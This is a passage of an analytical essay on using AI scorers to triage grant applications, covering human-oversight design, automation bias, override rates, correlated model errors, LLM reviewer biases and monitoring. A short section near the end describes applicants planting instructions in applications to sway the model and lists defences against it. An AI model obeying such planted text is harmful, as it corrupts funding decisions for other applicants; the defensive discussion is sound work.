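Independent scorers are hard to find. In the trial at "la Caixa", all three models flagged 116 proposals, at least two flagged 160, and at least one flagged 216. On average, each model flagged about 30% of the proposals. If their flags had been unrelated, all three would have agreed on only about 15. Some of the extra agreement must come from proposals that were weak, but the models also shared training data and probably some mistakes. Two very different methods might work better. In the Indian study, the keywords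 and the LLM both rejected 495 proposals. Rejecting only those would have lost at most 68 of the committee's choices, and perhaps far fewer, but the paper doesn't report how many.

The funder could instead use a lottery within a band. It would reject the lowest 2,000 applications and draw lots among the next 2,000, sending half to full review and rejecting the rest. This would still screen out 3,000 applications, and it would lose about 109 of the best 1,000, compared with 102 under a hard cut-off. But because the 1,000 sent to review are a random half of the band, the funder could use the number of good ones among them to estimate how many it rejected in the other half. I think that estimate is worth losing seven more good applications in a scorer's first live round, when the funder knows least about the scorer's errors.

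Readers at "la Caixa" suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the initial screening. The foundation refused because about 30% of proposals reaching peer review were still immature, and it could not guarantee outstanding winners. That objection doesn't apply to a lottery that only decides which borderline applications get reviewed, because reviewers still choose the winners.

### Can staff do it without AI?

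UKRI and other funders are testing whether their own staff could do triage. UKRI's *Desk Rejection Shadow Experiment* (2026) asks staff who run funding calls to score applications, then compares their scores with those of external reviewers. As in other shadow tests, every application still gets its normal review, so funders can count the weak applications that staff would have let through and the good ones they would have rejected.

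Several funders are taking part in the experiment, sharing scores through RoRI to get a larger sample. In *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders*, Stafford (2026) says that the experiment tests whether staff can predict the proposals "with the least likelihood of success", and that RoRI was recruiting schemes due to finish by the end of 2026. There are no published results yet, and full results will probably come after April 2027, when UKRI's staff survey, *Desk rejection shadow experiment post-experiment survey UPDATED* (2026), closes.

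The survey asks staff how many minutes they spent on each application and whether anything in their training or background affected their ability to score. The time matters as much as the accuracy. If staff can match the 0.38 scorer in ten minutes per application, they could screen all 10,000 in about 1,700 hours. Having two people check every application the scorer flags would take 1,000 hours, but no one would look at the 7,000 applications the scorer passes.

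RoRI's *AI in Funding* says UKRI also plans to test AI for desk rejection. UKRI should have the AI score the same applications as the staff, then count how many fundable applications the AI and the staff would each have put in their lowest 30%.

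## Making human review a real check

Funders that use AI often promise to leave the final decision to a person. Marques and colleagues, for example, describe the output of both Portuguese systems as strictly recommendations. A funder can technically keep this promise by having someone click "approve", but the review is a real check only if that person has a fair chance of noticing a mistake and can change the result.

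Time limits what a reviewer can notice. Suppose a funder receives 10,000 applications and an officer signs off the AI's recommendation on each. Spending two minutes on each application would take one person 333 hours, or about nine weeks, while spending 45 minutes would take 7,500 hours, or between four and five years. In both cases the funder could truthfully say that a human made every decision. But an officer who reads 250 words a minute gets through only 500 words in two minutes, which is enough to see whether the AI's reasons sound sensible but not whether the application supports them.

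A funder that doesn't have 7,500 hours for review could focus on the 1,500 applications nearest the cut-off. If officers spend 45 minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of the rest, the total is about 1,400 hours. The other 8,500 applications then get almost no human check, and the funder should say so openly.

### Rules that require a human

Many laws rest on the assumption that human oversight works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency can get around such a rule by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none defines the word precisely.

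Green argues that most research contradicts the assumption behind all 41. London police who checked a facial recognition system's matches accepted three times as many as were correct. US judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green also worries that a weak human check makes a bad algorithm look acceptable, and that the blame for its errors then falls on junior staff.

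He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, show that the proposed human oversight works, and get the public's approval. Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human monitors only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

Green's examples come mostly from systems that predict a risk and return a number. A grant scorer can also quote the sentences behind its score, which gives a reviewer something to check. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. So a funder can't assume that human oversight will fail, but does have to test whether it works.

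### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when they should not. A reviewer might miss an impossible budget because the scorer didn't flag it, or accept a low feasibility mark even though the delivery plan on the next page contradicts it.

People don't always show this bias. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to defer to the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

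*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a much larger test that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with people who make such decisions for a living. The researchers first had members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

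Next, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants, and earned more if they chose well. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair AI and a third from the generic AI. The researchers told those with advice which AI it came from, and warned the generic AI group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

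The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI did not, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The warning and the human check together did not prevent this discrimination.

The same people ignored a lot of useful advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more than people who had no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as an aversion to algorithms, with people overriding the advice partly to suit their own preferences.

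*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study of hiring in the United States, found much greater obedience. In each of four rounds, 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equal credentials, and the fifth was unqualified, to disguise the study's purpose. The first round had no AI. In the others, participants saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. The researchers wrote these themselves, imitating an AI, to control the amount of bias.

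Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI advice or the advice was neutral. When the AI was severely biased, they picked its preferred candidates about 90% of the time, according to the trade magazine HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Some participants' choices shifted even though they rated the advice poor or unimportant. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

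The 90% and the 55% measure different things, and the gap probably also reflects differences between the tasks. Wilson's candidates were equally qualified, so participants had no reason to reject the AI's choice. The European professionals had their own preferences and were choosing among applicants who differed. Grant reviewers deciding on applications near the funding line are more like Wilson's participants, because those applications are close in quality. A small bias in the scorer could decide many of these cases even if a person signs off on each one.

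LLMs seem to affect reviewers' scores less when they only help with reading and writing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML, a machine-learning conference that received 24,661 papers in 2026. Some reviewers could not use LLMs. Others could use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. The average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser rule, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. This is reassuring about LLMs as reading aids, but it is little evidence about the effect of showing reviewers a recommended mark.

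*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an earlier analysis of another machine-learning conference, ICLR, did find a difference. AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. But ICLR reviewers chose whether to use AI, so the more generous ones may have used it more. The ICML result is better evidence of cause because the rules were assigned at random.

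Better scorers may make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, Dell'Acqua argues that people have more reason to stop paying attention as the AI improves, and concludes that people and AI together may sometimes do best with a lower-quality AI. A funder shouldn't buy a worse scorer for this reason, but it should expect its reviewers to check less carefully once the scorer has been right for a few weeks. Explaining how the scorer works may not help much. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

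### When agreement is only influence

When reviewers see an AI's draft before they score, their agreement with it may only reflect its influence. Scores from SAGE, the scorer for nonprofit grants, had a rank correlation of 0.41 with those of reviewers who scored without it and 0.61 with those of reviewers who read its drafts first.

It takes surprisingly little influence to produce such a rise. Suppose each reviewer's final score mixes their own view with the AI's score, and the AI's score has weight w. If the two vary by the same amount and correlate at r, the final score correlates with the AI's at

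(w + (1 − w)r) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r).

With r = 0.41, a weight of 0.23 gives 0.61. Reviewers who moved less than a quarter of the way towards SAGE's draft would therefore account for the whole rise, even if neither they nor SAGE had become more accurate. (This is a rough calculation, because the 0.41 is for whole applications and the 0.61 is for single criteria.)

The reviewers' marks also seem to have moved toward the drafts. SAGE's scores were 0.57 points higher than the original reviewers' but only 0.24 points higher than those of reviewers who had read its drafts. If SAGE's scores stayed the same, the reviewers' scores rose by about a third of a point. Varapaev and colleagues acknowledge a possible "exposure effect" and suggest a study that randomly assigns reviewers access to SAGE.

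It is also unclear whether reviewers checked the Portuguese summaries, whose similarity to reviewers' own texts rose from 0.77 to 0.99 once reviewers could see them. A funder could test this by changing one fact in some drafts, such as a company's export sales, and counting how many of these errors remain in the reviewers' final versions. Staff would then correct the remaining errors before anyone used the summaries.

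For scores, a funder can measure influence directly by recording what a reviewer thought before and after seeing the AI's mark. The share of the distance they moved is

(final score − first score) / (AI score − first score).

A reviewer who gives an application a 2, sees that the AI gave it a 4, and settles on a 3 has moved halfway toward the AI's score. Reviewers are using the AI well if they move this far when it is right and hardly at all when it is wrong. If they move halfway in both cases, they are averaging their scores with the AI's, which software could do for less money.

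### Five designs and what they cost

The table compares five ways to organise the human check for 10,000 applications. It assumes that a full reading takes 45 minutes, that each application has one main reviewer, and that triage screens out 3,000. The other times are illustrative.

| Design | Work involved | Hours | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer scores first, then sees the AI's score | A full reading of every application, plus 5 minutes to compare | 8,333 | Scoring merit |
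| Reviewer sees the AI's evidence but not its score | 25 minutes each, if the quotations speed up reading | 4,167 | Long applications and fit with the call |
| Blind double scoring of a sample | Full readings of 500 random applications without AI | 375 extra | Any stage where reviewers normally see AI output |
| Second reader for all rejections | 10 minutes for each of the 3,000 | 500 extra | Triage |
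| Planted test cases | 100 full readings, plus 60 hours to prepare the cases | 135 extra | Document checks and triage |

Having the reviewer score first best protects against the AI's influence but saves no reading time. It makes sense when the AI is one of several reviewers, because the funder then needs fewer people per application. The software should store the reviewer's first score before it reveals the AI's, and keep both. Some reviewers may put less effort into a first score if they know they will see the AI's afterward, so the funder should compare their first scores with those of colleagues who never see the AI's.

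Even scores that reviewers give alone may not be independent of AI. In an anonymous survey after the ICML experiment, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. Among those under the looser rule, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. People who broke the rules may have been less willing to answer, so the true figures could be higher. If grant reviewers consult a chatbot similar to the AI scorer, they may repeat its mistakes, which would make the scorer look more accurate than it is. Reviewers often blamed workload and uncertainty about what the rules allowed, so a funder may get more honest first scores by assigning a manageable number of applications and setting a clear rule than by threatening reviewers.

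In another approach, tried at ICLR, reviewers wrote their reviews before an LLM commented on the text. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, which became longer and more informative. A funder could use this method to make vague reviews more useful to applicants without showing reviewers an AI's opinion of the application.

Reviewers who see only the AI's evidence have no score to drift towards, but the AI still influences them through its choice of quotations. If it quotes four weaknesses and no strengths, they can guess the score. The AI can also miss a relevant document, so reviewers should search the original application themselves whenever it returns "not found".

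Blind double scoring costs less because it covers only a sample of applications. One reviewer works as usual with the AI's output, and another scores the same application without it. If the assisted scores are consistently closer to the AI's than the blind scores are, the difference measures the AI's influence on reviewers. The funder needs to pick the sample at random, because officers would probably pick applications they already have doubts about.

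Having a second person read rejected applications suits triage. But a second reader who knows that the scorer and a colleague have both rejected an application may agree without checking it properly. The second reader should not see the first reader's verdict and ideally should not know which applications the scorer flagged. Hiding the flags completely would have been too much work for "la Caixa", but a funder could compromise by mixing the 3,000 flagged applications with 1,000 others. At ten minutes each, the extra applications would add 167 hours of reading, but readers could no longer assume that every application in the pile is weak.

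Planted test cases are applications in which staff have hidden a known fault, paired with an AI draft that overlooks it. For triage, staff can do the reverse and pair a strong application with a recommendation to reject it. Reviewers should know that the funder runs such tests but not which applications are tests, and staff must remove the test cases before ranking. The tests are especially useful when the AI scorer rarely makes serious mistakes, because reviewers then get little practice in catching them. If the scorer makes a serious mistake in one application out of 100, a reviewer who handles 40 has about a two in three chance of never seeing one (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67).

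Reviewers miss many flaws even without AI. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. If grant reviewers catch 20% of planted flaws when they have the AI's draft, the funder can't tell whether the draft made them careless unless it also tests reviewers on the same cases without the draft.

In document checks, planted cases should include items the system has cleared. The Portuguese system labelled matching items "No Verification Needed", which reviewers could reasonably take as permission to move on. The label saves time, but it limits the human check to what the system has flagged. Planting a few false invoices that match the form would show whether reviewers ever check items with that label.

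### What a reviewer needs

Under any of these designs, reviewers need enough time to disagree with the AI. Agreeing takes seconds, but to disagree, a reviewer has to find the passage the AI misread and write down why it matters. If managers set targets that reviewers can meet only by mostly agreeing, they are in effect capping the override rate. Software can record how long each application stays open, and a median of 40 seconds would show that at least half of the applications weren't properly reviewed.

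Reviewers also need the expertise to score the application without help, and they need to see the whole application beside the AI's draft. Expertise doesn't develop without feedback. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A funder can provide some feedback by showing reviewers how they did on planted cases. It could also give them written guidance to override the draft when it misquotes the application, misses an attachment or applies the wrong line of the rubric, but not merely because they like or dislike the applicant.

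A reviewer's override should take effect unless a named senior official reverses it and gives a reason. The acting chair of the US humanities endowment had no such protection when he objected to cancelling grants, and DOGE's staff cancelled them anyway.

Penalties for overriding can be small and unintended. If reviewers have to write a paragraph only when they disagree with the AI, tired reviewers will agree. It is better to ask for one sentence and a page reference either way. Managers' wishes also affect reviewers' decisions. In interviews, the personnel and banking professionals described their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Officers who know that the director wants 3,000 rejections by Friday will probably not rescue many applications, whatever their written powers. If they miss a mistake because they had only two minutes to find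 it, whoever set that time limit should be held responsible.

### Reading the override rate

The override rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that reviewers change. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations to pass or reject, and 80 of them are wrong. If reviewers override five, they correct at most five of the 80 mistakes. If they override 400, at least 320 of those changes replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

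An override rate near zero suggests reviewers are approving whatever they see, unless the scorer is almost perfect at the task, as it might be when comparing invoice totals. A very high rate means the scorer is much worse than its tests suggested, reviewers don't trust it, or they are following their own preferences, as the US judges did. Reviewers can lose trust over small errors, as some did with the Portuguese home-energy claims. In all three cases, the funder is paying for a scorer that saves little work.

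A moderate rate isn't proof of good review either. Here are two groups of reviewers who each override 80 of the 1,000 recommendations:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 80 | 80 |
| Mistakes corrected | 60 | 10 |
| New mistakes made | 20 | 70 |
| Mistakes left | 40 | 140 |

Group A halves the number of mistakes, while group B leaves more than if it had accepted everything. If there are E mistakes at the start and reviewers make O overrides, C of which correct a mistake, E + O − 2C mistakes remain. Review therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides are right, and the override rate alone doesn't show whether they are. The readers at "la Caixa" overrode nearly a third of the flags in the first two rounds, but none of the applications they rescued won funding.

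To use this formula, the funder needs to estimate how many recommendations were wrong, which it can do by having several reviewers blindly score a random sample.

The funder should also compare override rates across reviewers and types of applicant. If applications go to reviewers at random and one officer overrides 2% while a colleague overrides 30%, the two are applying different standards, and a manager should have both rescore the same 20 applications. If officers override the AI in favor of urban firms twice as often as they do for rural firms with the same scores, their overrides may be cancelling a priority the council voted for.

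## Finding errors, bias and gaming once the system runs

Reviewers who override an AI scorer correct its mistakes one application at a time. The funder also has to find mistakes that recur across the whole funding call, including in applications nobody has opened.

### One habit, every applicant

Human reviewers also have bad habits, but these vary from reviewer to reviewer. Suppose one reviewer in ten takes a point off applications written in plain language, and three people read each application. A plain writer has a 27% chance of getting at least one of these reviewers (1 − 0.9³), and each one lowers the average score by a third of a point. If a single AI scorer with the same habit reads every application, every plain writer loses a full point.

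A second model is a weaker check than a second person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A funder that buys the two best models may therefore find that the second repeats most of the first one's mistakes.

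When models share errors, several funders can also wrongly reject the same applicant. The same study simulated 20 firms that each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' choices had been unrelated (0.75²⁰). All the firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants probably didn't suit it.

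This kind of exclusion can affect some groups more than others. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten fairly small models on pairs of invented job applicants. The share of applicants who failed with all ten models rose from 5.6% before the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, to 17.3% afterwards. The later figure ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's age, sex and race, with age making most of the difference. The later training also made the models better at matching skills to jobs, so some of the extra agreement was an improvement. Both studies concern hiring, but grant applicants would face the same risk if several funders bought similar scorers.

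Two older government systems, which applied fixed rules to records and used no machine learning, show how far a repeated error can spread. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year and compared it with what they had reported each fortnight. Someone who had worked only in the summer therefore appeared to have hidden income all winter. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. A tribunal had begun ruling against the method in 2017, but officials kept using it on other people until late 2019.

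Michigan used its MiDAS system to accuse people of unemployment fraud from 2013 to 2015. The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the system had made without staff involvement, and 93% were wrong. Many people missed their chance to object because the notice went to an old address or to an online account they no longer used.

In both cases the authority left individuals to prove the system wrong, then treated each successful challenge as an isolated case. Rejected grant applicants are less able to spot a pattern because they can't see how the scorer treated anyone else, so the funder has to look for one.

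### Sampling the rejections

The most direct check is to fully review a random sample of rejected applications. Suppose a scorer rejects 7,000 of 10,000 applications. Staff would pick 300 of the 7,000 at random and mix them with applications that passed, so that reviewers can't tell which are which.

Suppose the reviewers would have passed none of the 300. If the true share of wrongful rejections is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The funder can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the same limit.) But 1% of 7,000 is 70, so even this result is consistent with about 70 wrongful rejections.

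| Wrongful rejections found in 300 | Best estimate among 7,000 | 95% confident that the number is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 70 |
| 1 | 23 | about 110 |
| 3 | 70 | about 180 |
| 10 | 233 | about 390 |

Even if reviewers find only three errors in a sample of 300 applications, the funder has probably lost about 70 good applications among all 7,000 and may have lost 180. With three reviewers each spending 45 minutes on an application, fully reviewing the sample takes 675 hours, compared with 15,750 hours for all 7,000.

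An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. Suppose volunteer-run organisations sent in 350 of the 7,000 rejected applications. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of theirs. Even if all 15 rejections were right, the true error rate for volunteer-run organisations could be as high as 18%, or about 60 of the 350. Staff would need to read about 60 of these organisations' rejected applications, and find no errors, to bring that limit down to 5%.

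If staff deliberately read extra applications from one group, they have to estimate the errors in each group separately and add the results. Suppose there are 7,000 rejections, 350 of them of volunteers. Staff find six errors in 60 rejected applications from volunteers and one in 240 from everyone else. The estimated number of wrongful rejections is 350 × 6/60 + 6,650 × 1/240, or about 63, of which 35 are of volunteers. Applying the combined error rate of 7 in 300 to all the rejections would give about 160, which is too high because volunteers make up a fifth of the sample but only a twentieth of the rejections.

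A funder cannot sample every combination of region, size, field and language, so it should choose a few groups before the call closes, based on the elected body's priorities and the biases researchers have already found in similar models.

### What kinds of bias researchers have found

A sample can show that a group is at a disadvantage but not why. To find causes, researchers change one feature of a document, keep the rest the same and see whether the score changes. They have mostly done this with academic papers, because grant applications are usually confidential.

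The clearest recent result is that AI reviewers can favor confident language. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 conference papers in a confident version and a cautious version with the same findings. Six other models then reviewed both versions, and all six preferred the confident one, choosing it between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the cautious one. The average difference in score on a ten-point scale ranged from 0.1 for GPT-5.5 to 0.8 for GLM4.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

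Most of this seems to be a penalty for caution. The cautious versions had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals and scored lower with all six models. The confident versions beat the originals with only two of the six. So an ordinary applicant would gain little by sounding more confident, but one who hedges far more than usual could lose a good deal. This could matter more for grants than for papers, since a proposal describes work that may fail and a good rubric calls for applicants to admit that.

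By the study's measure, Sonnet also agreed with the human reviewers more closely (0.882) than they agreed with one another (0.835). But it had the largest preference ratio for confident wording. A scorer could therefore pass a test against past reviews and still have a serious bias.

The researchers also rewrote the papers in styles typical of native and non-native English writers, and found no significant difference in scores. Both versions were grammatical, so the result doesn't cover applications with grammatical mistakes. In a further test on 126 papers, the researchers told the models to put substantial weight on style and presentation. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often, so a funder could create a language bias by adding one line about presentation to its rubric.

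Evidence on length is harder to interpret. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, found that journal articles with longer abstracts scored higher, but thought that these articles might be better. To test this, Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared ChatGPT's scores with expert ones. In many fields, longer and more complex abstracts were more strongly associated with high scores from ChatGPT than from experts. For 500 articles in clinical medicine, the number of words per sentence correlated at 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.15 with an expert's. In biological sciences, both correlations were close to zero. Thelwall himself was the expert for these articles, but average scores from Britain's national research assessment gave a similar pattern.

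Length alone can't explain which texts models score higher. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by LLMs, even though these were shorter and had shorter sentences. In the same study, human-written papers scored higher after an LLM polished them without changing the content.

The test closest to grant scoring used one-page research plans and found a similar preference. Liu and colleagues reported the gap of almost a point out of five in average scores, and also compared the plans project by project. The human panel preferred the human-written plan in five of the eight projects, while both main AI reviewers preferred the AI-written plan in all eight.

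Models also respond to prestige. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini ten published papers attributed to invented authors, some at Harvard or Stanford and others at little-known public universities nearby. Attributing a paper to a less prestigious university lowered its score by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that high-status institutions, senior authors and long publication lists could each turn a rejection into an acceptance. Sometimes the final ratings looked neutral, and the preference appeared only in the probabilities a model assigned to each possible score.

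Even a 1% penalty might matter, because LLM scores are so close together. On the larger ESRC call in the UK experiment by Thelwall and colleagues, it would lower an average application's score by about 0.05 points, a fifth of the standard deviation of Gemma's scores. That would move the application down about eight places in every hundred. This calculation combines the penalty from one model with the spread of scores from another, so it shows only that small percentages can matter.

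Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations, and cite evidence that telling a model to be fair gives shallow or unstable results. A funder can hide identities more reliably from a model than from people, because the model sees only the text it receives. But even with the names removed, GPT-4o-mini could tell who wrote six of the ten papers, and the team had to alter titles and abstracts to stop it. Staff should therefore ask the model to guess who wrote a blinded application. If track record is a criterion, they can have it scored separately, so that a famous university can't raise the mark for feasibility.

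The prestige penalty that Howell and colleagues found at the editor stage also differed by field, at 0.5% in the physical sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. Thelwall and Kurt, who scored 117,650 articles from 26 fields, advise adjusting ChatGPT's scores for field and year. A funder could adjust for field by ranking applications within each one, but then each field would get the same share of places whatever the quality of its applications. That is a decision about priorities, which the funder should make openly.

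### When applicants adapt

Applicants change how they write once they know that a model is reading. Many already make the simplest change, which is to have an LLM polish the application. If everyone does this, the scorer has less information for telling applications apart. The averages that Liu and colleagues report imply that ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave 23 of the 24 AI-written plans full marks for clarity. The human reviewers still saw differences, with averages from 3.44 for ChatGPT's plans to 4.16 for DeepSeek's.

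Ideas may be converging too. *The Rise of Large Language Models* compared grants by the same investigator, using real US proposals and awards. Projects with higher LLM use were more similar to work the agency had recently funded. Awards with high use ranked lower in distinctiveness than those with low use, by about 5 percentile points at the National Science Foundation and 4 at NIH. At NIH, high use was also associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. Human reviewers made these decisions, so the figures don't measure bias in an AI scorer.

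To check whether LLMs had only made the prose more similar, the researchers had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewriting hardly changed the abstracts' measured distinctiveness, which suggests that the projects themselves had become more similar. But the study can't rule out that investigators use LLMs more often when they are proposing something conventional.

According to Times Higher Education, Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon predict in a *Nature* article that reviewers facing many high-quality bids will have to make "largely arbitrary choices". NIH has responded by refusing applications that AI has substantially developed. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans impossible to enforce, and the results from the research plans support that view. Human reviewers mistook 28% of the human-written plans for AI work. The two strongest models identified all 32 plans correctly, but the AI-written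 plans were unedited output from 2025 models. A funder that rejected people because a detector flagged their applications would also have little proof to show them.

Rees and Wilsdon would instead shift attention from the proposal to the applicants' record, with AI comparing their publications, collaborations and careers. Polished writing would matter less, but a model would have more of the signals that *Justice in Judgment* found it overvalues, and newcomers would have little to show. A better first step is to ask for evidence that is hard to produce with a chatbot. For example, applicants to the council's scheme for rural firms submit twelve months of fuel bills, and staff can check the winners' bills with the supplier before paying.

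Applicants can also give a chatbot their draft and the published criteria, ask for a score and revise until it rises. Some revisions will improve the project, for example by prompting a firm to get a quote it had forgotten. Others will only add phrases that raise the score. To tell which is happening, the funder can compare the scorer's marks with blind human marks on a random sample every year. If the scorer's average has risen by half a point since last year and the human average hasn't changed, applicants have probably learned to raise their scores without improving their projects.

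A more direct form of gaming is to plant text in an application that the model may treat as an instruction. The funder needs several defences, because none is reliable alone:

- The software compares the text going to the model with what a person sees on the page, and sends any mismatch to staff.
- The prompt labels the application as material to assess and never as instructions.
- The model can return only scores and quotations in fixed fields, and has no access to other applications, email or the internet.
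- A separate check looks for passages addressed to a reviewer or an AI.
- Security staff test the scorer with planted cases of their own before each call.

A person should review every alert before anyone accuses an applicant. A project on AI safety might quote the flagged text as an example, or a small charity might have copied it in with a template. The call for applications should state the penalty for including such text on purpose.

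### How much of the rubric to publish

Keeping the rubric secret would mostly protect insiders, though some officials will want to do so because publishing it makes gaming easier. Large universities and grant consultants see enough applications and results to work out what scores well, but a village hall committee that applies once in ten years would need the published rubric to know.

The harm from publishing a rubric depends on what the rubric rewards. If a 5 requires a 40% cut in emissions, proved by fuel bills, the surest way to get it is to make the cut, which is what the council wanted. But if a 5 requires only a "compelling account of environmental benefits", applicants can get it by writing persuasively, even if the benefits are small. When officials worry that publishing a criterion would invite gaming, they should usually rewrite it rather than keep it secret.

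The funder should therefore publish everything that affects who deserves the money, including the criteria, weights, score descriptions and thresholds. It can withhold material used only to catch errors and cheating, such as the test applications, the planted cases and the choice of rejections to sample, but an auditor should still see this material. The funder can publish the exact prompt after the awards so that people can check that it matched the rubric. This does little harm if the funder rewords the prompt before the next call.

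If a funder lets applicants try the scorer on a draft, as "la Caixa" has planned, the tool could report missing documents and unanswered questions without giving a score. Applicants who could score their drafts without limit would learn to write for the model.

### Changes, halts and putting mistakes right

Small changes to a scorer can change the outcome for many applications. On the smaller ESRC call in the UK experiment, Gemma gave an average score of 4.41 with the short instructions and 4.82 with the long ones. With a fixed cut-off of 4.6, the average application would have passed only with the long instructions.

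The funder should therefore rerun a fixed test set after any change to the model, the prompt, the document converter or the code. A useful set might hold 200 past applications, plus copies altered to use cautious language, name a less famous institution or omit the delivery plan. Before making a change, staff should run the old version twice to see how much the results vary by chance. If six applications cross the cut-off between those two runs and 19 cross it after the change, the new version is behaving differently, and staff should read those 19 before anyone approves the new version.

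Nobody should use the test set to improve the prompt, because good results on it would then be weak evidence that the system scores real applications well. If a supplier hosts the model, staff should also run the test set every week while the call is open, in case the supplier has changed something without telling them. Any change to the system after scoring has begun requires rescoring every application in the call.

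The funder also needs to decide in advance what will make it stop. During a call, with thousands of applicants waiting, it is easy to explain away a bad result. These triggers are examples:

| Check | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of rejections | Three wrongful rejections in 300 | All rejections based on the scorer |
| Extra sample from one group | Four wrongful rejections in 60 | Rejections in that group, until people have read them |
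| Fixed test set | Over twice as many applications cross the cut-off as in two runs of the old version | Use of the new version |
| File handling | One type of attachment missing from the extracted text | Scoring of every application that includes it |
| Planted instructions | One that changed a score | All scoring, until staff have searched the other files |

A trigger set at three wrong rejections will sometimes go off by chance. If 35 of the scorer's 7,000 rejections (0.5%) are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain three or more of them about 19% of the time. If 140 (2%) are wrong, it will contain three or more about 94% of the time. A funder that gets too many false alarms can enlarge the sample. Raising the trigger to five would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss more of the serious failures. A named official who isn't responsible for meeting the call's deadline should have the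 power to halt the scorer.

After a halt, the funder has to find every applicant the error affected, whether or not they complained. Suppose staff discover in the sixth week that the document converter dropped covering letters, some of which contained suppliers' quotes. If the funder has stored the original files and the extracted text, staff can search for all 420 applications that had a covering letter. They fix the converter and rescore those applications. Any that now clear the cut-off go to full review, and no applicant who had already passed loses their place to make room for them.

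By then the funder may have promised all its money to other people. It should honour those awards and keep a reserve for the applicants it wrongly turned away. The size of the reserve follows from the sampling:

reserve = wrongful rejections × chance of winning after full review × average award.

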